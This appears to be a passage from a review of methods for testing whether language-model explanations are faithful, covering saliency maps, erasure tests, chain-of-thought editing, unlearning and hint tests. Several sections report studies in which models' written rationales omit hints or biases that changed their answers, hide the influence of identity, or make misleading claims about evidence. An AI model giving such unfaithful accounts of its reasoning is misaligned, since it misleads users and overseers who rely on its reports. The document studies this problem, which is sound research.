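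Attention carries some information about which words matter, but the dispute gives no particular reason to consider it the best measure. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants word importance should use attention when other saliency methods exist for that purpose. Using those methods is a sensible default, though Basu and Chakraborty found that attention beat gradients on short sentiment texts.

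Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the maps. A faithful map should change, because randomizing the weights removes what the model learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures may have come from the image tasks rather than the methods.

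The check is easy to repeat on text. If the map still highlights "hike" and "food" after someone randomises the model's weights, it is not showing what the model learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a useless map can also change when the weights do.

Saliency methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), which Sarpong and Commey cite, measured this disagreement across six methods. The methods may disagree because they measure different things. Deleting "hike", slightly changing its numerical representation, and averaging its contribution over many orders can give different scores even when each is done correctly. But a user with six conflicting maps can still pick whichever looks best, so it is safer to choose the method before seeing the maps, based on what the user wants to know.

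*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) makes the most general objection. It covers methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. The paper proves that, for some models, these scores are no better than random guessing at answering questions such as how the output responds to a small change in the input. This is because the scores depend partly on the model's behaviour far from the input, and a flexible model can behave quite differently nearby.

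This worst-case result doesn't show how often trained language models behave so badly. It also doesn't cover occlusion, whose scores need not add up in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and running the model on inputs that answer it. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still choose "backpack" for a short walk can change the walk in the question to a short one and run the model again.

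### Generated answers and closed models

Faithfulness is harder to test when the model writes a paragraph, because there is no single label to compare and removing a sentence from the prompt may change the answer's wording without changing its meaning. Deleting an instruction such as "answer in one word" may also change the output completely, so a saliency method can give the instruction a high score even though it had nothing to do with choosing "backpack".

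Large models may also be able to answer without the removed text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tested generated biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from memory. A weak result on such a test doesn't necessarily mean the map highlighted the wrong sentences.

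When a model reasons in several steps, the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate text the model writes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for these indirect effects. On two datasets, one of them multi-step question answering, its method did better than the simpler approach in all 40 erasure-based comparisons, by 11% on average.

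Closed models add another problem, since outsiders may receive only text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed a method called MExGen for this situation:

1. Split the input into sentences, and exclude parts that need no explanation, such as the instructions.
2. Remove or replace some of the sentences and run the model again.
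3. Turn each new output into a number by measuring how similar its text is to the original answer. If the model's probabilities are available, use the average log-probability of the original answer's words instead.
4. Compute a score for each sentence from these numbers, using occlusion or a cheaper version of LIME or SHAP.
5. Split the most important sentences into phrases or words, and repeat.

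Scoring sentences first, and then only the words in the highest-scoring sentences, saves many runs. With occlusion, scoring every word in a passage of 30 sentences with 20 words each would take 600 runs. Scoring the sentences and then the words in the top three takes about 90. MExGen's version of LIME also limits the number of altered texts, for example to ten per sentence or word scored, and changes only a few parts at a time.

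MExGen's gains varied by task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the text in order of importance and measured the total effect on the output. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a paragraph, MExGen's version of LIME scored 61.2, occlusion 59.9, and an existing version of SHAP 59.4. On news summaries from a small model, MExGen's LIME scored 14.7 and the existing SHAP 10.7. All of these methods alter the input and observe the output, so the test is less biased between them than it would be in a comparison with gradient methods. The SQuAD experiment used the model's probabilities, so it doesn't show how well MExGen explains answers from a model that returns only text.

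Eighty-eight machine-learning practitioners also viewed summaries with highlighted source text. They thought that highlights based on text similarity explained the model better than highlights based on its own probabilities. This is encouraging for people who use closed models, but it is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

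## Comparing the words a model names with the words a saliency method finds

An erasure test can also score a list of words that the model names. A researcher can ask a model which words of the hike question mattered to its answer and mask those words, then separately mask the top words of a saliency map. This is the most direct comparison of the two explanations' faithfulness, because both are sets of input words and the same test can score both. The results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers set up the comparison.

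### How to run the comparison

1. Give the model the question with a fixed prompt and record its answer.
2. In a follow-up message, ask for the k words that mattered most. A common choice for k is the number of words that people highlighted in that example.
3. Compute a saliency map on the same model for the answer it gave, even if that answer is wrong. Rank only the words of the question, leaving out the instructions, and take the top k.
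4. Mask the named words, put the question to the model again with the prompt from step 1, and record whether the answer changes. Do the same with the top words of the map.
5. Repeat step 4 with k random words, with the words that people highlighted, and with every word masked.

Each masked question needs a new conversation, because the old one still contains the full question and the model's first answer.

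The people who highlighted the words knew nothing about the model. If masking their words changes the answer as often as masking the words the model named, the model could have produced its list from general knowledge of which words usually matter. A good score would then not be evidence that the model can report on its own computation.

Masking the same number of words for each method is difficult because the model may name words that don't appear in the question. Suppose k is 3 and the model lists "hiking", "food" and "backpack". The question contains "hike" but not "hiking", and "backpack" appears only among the options, so the researcher can mask only "food". For the saliency map, the researcher masks three words, which have a better chance of changing the answer. One solution is to count the named words that occur in the question and cut all the other lists to that length.

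This test does not cover written rationales. The rationale "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" shares only the content word "food" with the question, and masking that word would not test the claim about backpacks. A model could also name the right words and then write something misleading about them.

### ChatGPT against occlusion and LIME

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score every word of their 100 film reviews from −1 to 1, either before or after it gave the label. They compared these scores with those from occlusion and LIME. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The last column gives the share of words they had to remove, starting with the most important, before the label changed, so lower is better.

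| Order | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flips after removing the top word | Share removed before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | ChatGPT's own | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.55 |
| | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.57 |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.50 |
| Label first | ChatGPT's own | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 |
| | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 |

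No method is clearly best. Occlusion scores highest on how often removing one word changes the model's prediction, because Zhou and Shah proved that no method can beat it on that measure. Most of the other differences between methods are a few hundredths, measured on 100 reviews.

Huang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for a few important words, without scores, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Removing the named words lowered ChatGPT's confidence by 0.10 when it named them before the label and 0.11 when it named them afterwards. For LIME's words, the drops were 0.17 and 0.18. But ChatGPT's confidence fell slightly less when it read only the named words than when it read only LIME's. The named words were probably good evidence for the label, and the rest of the review often contained enough evidence to replace them.

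The near-tie may reflect the test more than the explanations. ChatGPT gave its confidence as a round number and hardly changed it when words were removed. It gave 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and 0.80 to "One of the, movies". As a result, occlusion gave a score of exactly zero to 82.6% of words when ChatGPT scored the words first, and to 54.5% when it gave the label first. These tied words were ranked in random order.

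ChatGPT's own scores were just as coarse. Reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.7 different scores per review when it gave the scores before the label, and 5.7 when it gave the label first. Showing it examples with finer scores didn't solve this, and it tended to copy the example's score whenever a word appeared again. Huang and colleagues concede that their measures may not separate good explanations from bad ones. The three methods scored about the same on those measures, even though they often disagreed about which words mattered. The published comparison also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show that any of the methods beat chance.

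### Flip rates before and after fine-tuning

Fayyaz and colleagues counted changed labels instead of using written confidence figures. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they had access to attention weights and gradients. The table shows how often labels changed (the flip rate) for e-SNLI after fine-tuning, and for guessing medical specialities from biographies before fine-tuning.

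| Masked words | e-SNLI, tuned: Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Biographies, untuned: Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| Attention | 43.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| Plain gradient | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 27.0% |
| Input-times-gradient | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
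| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Highlighted by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Every word | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 71.0% | 67.6% |

On e-SNLI, the plain gradient found words that flipped half of Mistral's labels, about three times as many as the words Mistral named. On the biographies, however, the words Llama-3 named beat those from all three saliency methods by at least eight points. That advantage disappeared after fine-tuning, when Llama-3's words flipped 16.1% of labels and those found by input-times-gradient flipped 18.8%, a difference of only three of the roughly 110 biographies.

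A researcher who had chosen input-times-gradient in advance would have found it more faithful than named words in all nine combinations of model and dataset after fine-tuning. It led by 13 to 25 points on e-SNLI and by at most 8 on the other two datasets. Attention was less faithful than named words for Llama-2 on e-SNLI and for Llama-3 on the biographies, so Fayyaz and colleagues overstate the result when they report that attribution was more faithful in every case.

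The e-SNLI results before fine-tuning are of little use because of the bias towards one label. The models got between 31% and 38% right, while random guessing among three labels would get 33%.

On FEVER, the untuned Mistral's flip rate was 15.0% when masking words chosen by the plain gradient, 12.2% for random words, and 1.7% both for words the model named and for the whole text. Most of those flips probably came from breaking up the text in odd places. Without the random-word and whole-text controls, the gap between the gradient and the named words could easily have looked like a large advantage for saliency.

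In the tuned e-SNLI results, masking the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named flipped fewer labels than masking random words. This is probably because fewer words were masked, not because the models picked the least important ones. Fayyaz and colleagues capped the number of words each method could mask, but they acknowledge that a model could still name too few words or name some that were not in the text. Part of the gap between saliency and named words may therefore come from how well the models followed instructions.

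### Studies that find a tie

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, compared the words four open models named with the words layer-wise relevance propagation found. The models labelled short film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and looked for signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime, in long news articles. Brandl and Eberle masked each set of words and measured the probability the model still gave to the correct answer. The better explanation varied with the model and the task, but overall the two were about equally faithful. Words that people had highlighted did about as well as either.

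Readers would find the words the models named much more plausible than the words relevance propagation found. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the English reviews, the words named by three of the four models agreed with human highlights at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, while the words from relevance propagation mostly scored close to zero. However, the faithfulness test gave no reason to trust the named words more.

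A revised version of the paper covers newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In this version, a greedy search sorts the named words by their effect on the model's output before the test. This complicates the comparison because the tested list is then partly a saliency ranking. The named words have a weaker effect when they are in random order.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters classify 200 food recalls by hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment. The researchers masked a fifth of the text at a time, first starting with the words ranked most important and then starting with those ranked least important. If the ranking is faithful, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second.

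On the recalls, named words, human highlights and a new gradient-based method did best overall. On the reviews, named words did about as well as gradient and attention methods. Named words and human highlights both did better in the second run, but Randl and colleagues warn against reading this as greater faithfulness. Gradient and attention methods often give high scores to punctuation, which may help a model process a sentence without giving it information about the hazard or sentiment.

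The results suggest that models name the words a person would name. In the recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually identify the hazard, the named words correlated with both human highlights and input-times-gradient. All three may have picked out the same obvious word. In the film reviews, where the evidence was more spread out, the named words did not correlate with any of the internal methods.

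Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the work to three tasks and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They again found that the words a model names largely agree with human judgement but do not fully reflect the model's decision process. They describe the list of words as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data.

A newer comparison favours saliency. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used about 6,000 segments of classroom transcripts rated for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Deleting sentences with high SHAP scores typically changed the predicted rating more than deleting sentences picked out by a language model's rationales. However, SHAP is itself based on deletion, which gives it an advantage on this test.

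### Named words in question answering

Most of these experiments use text classification, but Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, also included two multiple-choice reading tests, bAbI-1 and MCTest, along with film reviews and RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. They asked the model to list the words it could not answer without, and replaced those words in the passage with a visible redaction mark. They then asked the question again in a new conversation and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They counted the list as faithful if the model could no longer answer.

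bAbI-1 contains simple stories about where people are. If a passage reads "Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden", and the question is where Mary is, the model should name "Mary" and "kitchen". With both redacted, it should answer "unknown". The question and the options stay as they were.

Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters produced faithful lists on bAbI-1 and RTE, but not on MCTest or the film reviews. Mistral, with only 7 billion parameters, did far better than the other models on the film reviews. The smallest Llama-2 and Falcon models did very poorly. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the large Llama-2, so its failures were probably not due to the particular wording used. Even for the same model, faithfulness on one task does not reliably predict faithfulness on another.

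Allowing "unknown" makes sense for chat models, which often decline to answer when a crucial part of the text is missing. But the prompt says that the text may contain redacted words, so a model could pass by answering "unknown" just because it sees the redaction marks. Redacting the same number of random words would show how often this happens. The list of words could also be any length, so a model that named every word would pass, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this in practice.

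They did not compute saliency maps, so their results cannot show which explanation is better for question answering. That comparison is still missing for questions like the one about the hike, where much of what the model needs is knowledge about backpacks that the words in the question don't supply.

### Why the results differ

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the inconclusive results of earlier work to low accuracy. This is convincing for the untuned models on e-SNLI, since a model that gives every example the same label isn't basing that label on particular words. It doesn't explain the ties on film reviews, where ChatGPT was 85% to 88% accurate when it also had to score every word, and most of Brandl and Eberle's models were about 98% accurate on the English reviews. The likelier cause of those ties is that other words in a review can make up for the masked ones.

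Fine-tuning makes the test more informative, but it may also favour saliency. Fayyaz and colleagues tuned the models to classify, not to explain. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama-3's named words and human highlights fell from an F1 score of 43.1 to 30.0, close to the 26.5 for random words, while the overlap for input-times-gradient rose from 44.6 to 49.2. Llama-3 had apparently become worse at naming words as it became better at the task. This decline can't fully explain saliency's advantage, because Llama-2's overlap barely changed, from 45.7 to 44.3, and its named words still flipped labels 13 points less often than those found by input-times-gradient. The e-SNLI result may still not apply to a general chatbot used without fine-tuning.

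Studies also differ in how they handle wrong answers. Madsen and colleagues discard them, and Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the answer was right. Excluding wrong answers has a practical purpose in tests that ask the model to edit a text until its label changes. If the model has mistaken a positive review for a negative one and the prompt asks for a negative version, the model can leave the review unchanged and still appear to pass. But excluding errors probably makes the named words look more accurate than they are. If models name the words a person would name, their lists should be most accurate when they reason like a person, which is more likely when they are right. Someone debugging a model mostly wants explanations of its mistakes, so the results should include them, preferably reported separately.

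Saliency maps also have a disadvantage because they cover the whole prompt. Brandl and Eberle found that the tokens with the highest relevance were typically part of the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a label. In the revised version, formatting tokens also receive relevance. These scores may be correct, since a model can't answer without knowing the task, but they don't help explain why it chose one label over another. If the researcher leaves out the instructions, the remaining top words may have only a small effect. Brandl and Eberle point to contrastive attribution as a remedy, which scores each word by how much it favours the chosen answer over an alternative. A word like "answer" that supports "backpack" and "house" equally would score near zero.

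The number of words selected can bias the comparison in either direction. In Brandl and Eberle's early experiments, a model given no limit returned 80% of the words in a film review, where people had highlighted about 30%. Setting a maximum helped, but Mixtral then named only 14% of the words in one set of English reviews, about half as many as people had highlighted. Brandl and Eberle set no limit for the news articles, and for one of the four signs of forced labour, Llama-3 named 23% of the text where people had highlighted 5%. The saliency method always selected as many words as people had highlighted. In that case, the test therefore removed more than four times as much text for Llama-3 as for the saliency method, which makes a tie a rather good result for saliency.

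With all this taken into account, the case for named words is weak. They usually beat random words, and in a few settings they beat saliency, but none of these studies shows them to be reliably more faithful than a good saliency method. Fayyaz and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer input-times-gradient when the model's weights are available, at least for a model tuned to classify text. In all nine of their comparisons on tuned models, words highlighted by people also flipped more labels than the words the model named. People chose those words without access to the model's internals, so a model's list may also do well without any special knowledge of itself.

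These findings come mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, several of them years old. Larger models may be better at naming the words that influenced their answers. GPT-4 Turbo's lists scored 52.5 for overlap with human highlights on e-SNLI, higher than any of the open models. But this overlap measures plausibility, and Fayyaz and colleagues did not report flip rates for GPT-4 Turbo.

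### Cost, and asking for an edit instead

A model can name important words in one short reply, while LIME took Huang and colleagues about 20 minutes per review. Gradient methods are also fast, since they need only one backward pass through the network, so the time saved matters most for closed models, whose gradients are unavailable.

Asking for the important words in the same prompt as the label can lower accuracy. ChatGPT's accuracy on the reviews fell from 92% to 83% when the prompt also asked for a few important words after the label, and to 80% when the words came first. Randl and colleagues avoided this by asking for the words in a follow-up message, after the model had already given its answer.

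A model can also explain its answer by editing the text. The user asks it for a version with as few changes as possible that would have led to a different answer, then runs the model on that version in a new conversation. If the answer changes, those edits were enough to change it, though other edits might work too. With a list of named words, the user doesn't know whether changing those words would change the answer until someone masks them and checks.

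Success varies a lot by task. In Randl and colleagues' first study, Llama 3's edits changed its answer for 94% of film reviews but only 29% of food recalls. In the recalls, it often found the right word but replaced it with another hazard of the same kind, such as replacing salmonella with E. coli. The Gemma models tended to put the word in bold instead of replacing it. In Madsen and colleagues' tests, which include question answering, the Llama-2 and Mistral models were consistently successful only on film reviews.

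*Mind the Gap* deals with this by generating several edits with more randomness and keeping those that pass the check. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of working, seven attempts would produce at least one valid edit with probability 1 − 0.71⁷, or about 91%. The real figure would probably be lower because some texts are harder than others. Even with the extra attempts, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

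*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at making edits that change their own answers. When the prompt used a rationale to guide the edit, the edits were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but they changed the model's answer less often. A user who picks a prompt because its explanations look better could end up with less faithful ones. Comparing prompts by how often their edits change the answer would help avoid this.

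## Testing whether a written rationale is faithful

Researchers test whether a written rationale is faithful by editing the rationale and seeing whether the answer changes, or by editing the question and seeing whether the rationale mentions what changed the answer. They use these tests because masking words in the question can't test the claims in a rationale.

Editing the question is informative whether the model wrote its rationale before or after answering, but editing the rationale is informative only if the model wrote it first. Most of these experiments use chains of thought on multiple-choice questions, so they are closer to the hike question than the erasure tests on film reviews were.

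### Editing the rationale

Suppose a model writes this before it answers "backpack": "He will be walking for many hours. He needs something that holds food and leaves his hands free. A backpack does both." In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four ways of editing such a chain of thought. The table applies them to this invented example.

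| Edit | Procedure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Keep only the first sentence, or nothing, and ask for the answer | The answer changes | The model still picks "backpack" |
| Insert a mistake | Change "walking" to "sitting at home", let the model continue the reasoning from there, and ask for the answer | The answer changes, perhaps to "house" | The model still picks "backpack" |
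| Replace it with filler | Put a row of dots in its place, and repeat over many questions | Accuracy drops to the level of direct answering | Accuracy stays as high as with the reasoning |
| Paraphrase it | Have another model reword the opening, let the first model finish, and repeat over many questions | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy drops, so the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss |

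They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question from a 175-billion-parameter model, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and recorded the share of answers that differed from the one the model gave with its full reasoning. The scores below are roughly the average of that share over all the cutting points, so 0 means that cutting never changed the answer.

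| Test | Cutting | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy, direct → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
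| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

Removing the reasoning altogether changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on the three science tests. How often the reasoning changes answers is separate from how much it improves accuracy. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as it corrected.

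The scores on the science tests are low partly because high accuracy limits how often a model's answers can change. If a model gets 96% of the questions right both with and without reasoning, its two sets of answers can differ on at most 8% of them. The faithfulness test therefore can't show much reliance on reasoning when the questions are easy, and the difference in scores between ARC Easy and AQuA mostly reflects their difference in difficulty.

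A language model wrote the mistakes added to the reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of them plausible. In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model being tested clearly used the altered step, because it went on to calculate 6% and, since that was not an option, chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

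Filler did not raise accuracy on any of the tests, and paraphrasing made almost no difference. For this model, the benefit of reasoning came from neither the extra computation nor a hidden code in the wording. The filler result doesn't hold for every model, since Gekhman and colleagues later found that Gemini gained from a meaningless phrase.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, they found that reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. The likely reason is that a capable model already has the answer before it starts to write. They suggest using a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but the loss of capability is a serious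 drawback.

A researcher may want to judge a single rationale rather than average over a dataset. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces everything after a given step with filler, and counts the replaced part as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. By this rule, most chains of thought will have an unfaithful ending, because the last sentence often only repeats the conclusion. A more informative result to report is the earliest step after which filler no longer changes the answer. In the hike example, this might be the second sentence.

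Even a clear result in these tests is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues point out that a rationale may describe the model's real reason for an answer even if the model wrote it after settling on that answer, and may be misleading even if it changed the answer.

### Erasing a step from the model

Cutting a sentence out of the rationale doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. If someone deletes the sentence about needing free hands, the model still knows that people carry food in backpacks, and it may answer from that. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the knowledge itself:

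1. Ask the question once with reasoning and once without. Keep it only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train the model for five short rounds to make one of those sentences less likely. Update only a part of each layer that seems to store facts, and train only on content words, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to write reasoning at all.
4. Ask the question again without reasoning. If the answer has changed, the sentence passes.
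5. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next sentence. The rationale passes if any of its sentences does.

They measure how well the erasure worked as

efficacy = (p before − p after) / p before

where p is the probability the model gives to the sentence, adjusted for length. If p falls from 0.20 to 0.12, efficacy is 40%. The averages ran from 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for 100%, which would probably have damaged the model's ability to write fluently. Afterwards, the models still gave the same answers to about 95% to 99% of a set of other questions from the same dataset, and their accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

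In tests of four models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake did in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. On OpenBookQA, unlearning changed the answer for 44% to 69% of rationales, while inserting a mistake did so for 18% to 46%. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model that has two ways of reaching an answer may keep the answer after losing one.

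The figures could also be too high, because a rationale passes if erasing any one of its sentences changes the answer. If erasing an irrelevant sentence changed the answer 5% of the time, which the results on other questions suggest is possible, a five-sentence rationale would pass by accident with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a 2% rate, the probability would be about 10%. Most of the reported rates are well above these levels, but accidental passes could account for a good part of the lower ones.

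Unlearning a sentence that states the answer creates another problem. Training a model against "A backpack does both" may make it less likely to choose "backpack", whether or not it used the sentence in its reasoning. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, erasing the sentence that stated the prediction did lower the probability of that prediction. Testing the model on other questions would not detect this problem. A better control would be to unlearn an unrelated sentence about backpacks and see whether the answer changes just as often.

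They also report a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of answers that changed, and take it as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But more forceful training would probably change more answers even if the reasoning had no influence on the answers.

People were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. In a study of 100 examples, their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing that step. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human judgement to measure faithfulness.

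### Planting a hint

A hint test adds a known influence to the question and checks whether the rationale mentions it. The version in Zaman and Srivastava (2025), *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, works like this:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, here "backpack".
2. Choose one of the other options at random, and ask again in a new conversation with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is house."
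3. Keep the question only if the model switches to "house".
4. Read the new rationale, or have another model read it, and check whether it mentions the hint.

A rationale passes if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason, and fails if its only reason is that people keep food in their houses.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) popularised this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always the first option. Biases like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. They read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

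Models trained to reason at length did better, but their rationales still usually left out the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationale mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC Easy. They used the professor hint and two others. One hid the answer in a block of metadata. The other marked the suggested option with black squares, after marking the correct options in the worked examples the same way. At least 80% of the rationales failed for every combination of model, dataset and hint, and nearly all failed with the metadata and the squares. With two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the failure rate was as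 low as 65% on OpenBookQA.

One source of error in these rates is that models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose that rerunning 100 questions without a hint moves 5 answers to the option the hint would have suggested, and that adding the hint moves 25. About 5 of the 25 would then have moved anyway, and omitting the hint from the rationale is correct in those cases. Anyone running the test therefore needs the rerun without a hint as a baseline. Chen and colleagues adjust their scores for chance switches.

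The judge is also a source of error. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether each rationale mentioned the hint, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Because mentions are rare, that figure can hide many errors on the rationales that contain them. By their labels, only 36% of the rationales the model flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. The false flags and misses nearly cancel out in the total, since real mentions would be 0.36/0.31, or about 1.2, times as common as flagged ones. The overall rate may therefore be roughly right even though the verdicts on individual rationales are unreliable. They also repeated their main comparisons using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

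They argue that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a short rationale has to leave things out and another attempt might mention the hint. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k rationales mentions the hint, using the same formula as pass@k. With the professor's hint, the chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at 16 rationales, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was the metadata or the squares, extra attempts made little difference.

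This is weaker support than it looks. A user normally reads one rationale, not 16. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, a 0.9 chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would mean about a 13% chance in each attempt. Zaman and Srivastava also take the steady rise as evidence that the mentions are not random, but the measure has to rise with k even if they are random. A nearly flat line for the black squares may just mean that the models hardly ever mention them.

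### Inserting words and changing concepts

Hints are artificial, since real questions rarely include something like a professor's opinion. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) made smaller edits to the question itself. They inserted a word or short phrase, kept the cases where this changed the answer, and checked whether the new explanation contained the inserted text.

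Suppose adding "leftover" before "food" changes the answer to the hike question from "backpack" to "recycling center". The explanation passes if it mentions that the food is left over. If it reads "a recycling center is where people take things they no longer need", a check for the exact word would fail it, although "no longer need" arguably expresses the same idea. Exact matching may therefore overstate the failure rate.

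The opposite error is also possible. An explanation that repeated the whole question would contain every inserted word and could never fail. Siegel and colleagues (2024) address this in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They include insertions that did not change the answer, and measure how far each one moved the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ × Σ |p before − p after|

with the sum taken over the options. Suppose "leftover" moves "backpack" from 0.90 to 0.55, "house" from 0.07 to 0.10 and "recycling center" from 0.03 to 0.35. The answer is still "backpack", so Atanasova and colleagues' test would discard this case, but the shift is ½ × (0.35 + 0.03 + 0.32) = 0.35. The final score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole question earns nothing, because the explanation then mentions influential and irrelevant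 words alike.

Computing the shift requires the model's probabilities, which closed models may not provide. Without them, a researcher can ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

Single words are often a poor match for the reasons people care about. Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change whole concepts, such as a patient's age or a person's race:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed.
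2. The model under test answers each version several times, which gives an estimate of how much that concept affects its answers.
3. The researchers count how often the model's explanations describe the concept as an influence.
4. They compare the two. A faithful model cites the concepts with large effects and leaves out the ones with small effects.

On questions designed to reveal social bias, the researchers found explanations that hid the influence of people's identities. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. A test that adds a hint about a professor can't reveal these failures, which would matter most in practice. However, the method depends on edits that change only one factor. If changing a patient's age also makes the symptoms less typical, the researchers will attribute both effects to age.

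For the hike question, the obvious concept to edit is the length of the trip. A researcher could change the "really long hike" to a short walk, then to a stay at home, and check whether the model's explanations mention the hike roughly in proportion to how much the edits change its answers.

### Adding noise to the input

Another test doesn't require assuming which part of the question matters. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words in T5, and measured the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the rationales at each level. If the answers had stayed accurate at noise levels that made the rationales much worse, the model would probably have been computing the two separately. On CommonsenseQA and natural language inference, answer accuracy and rationale quality began to fall at similar levels of noise and then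 declined together.

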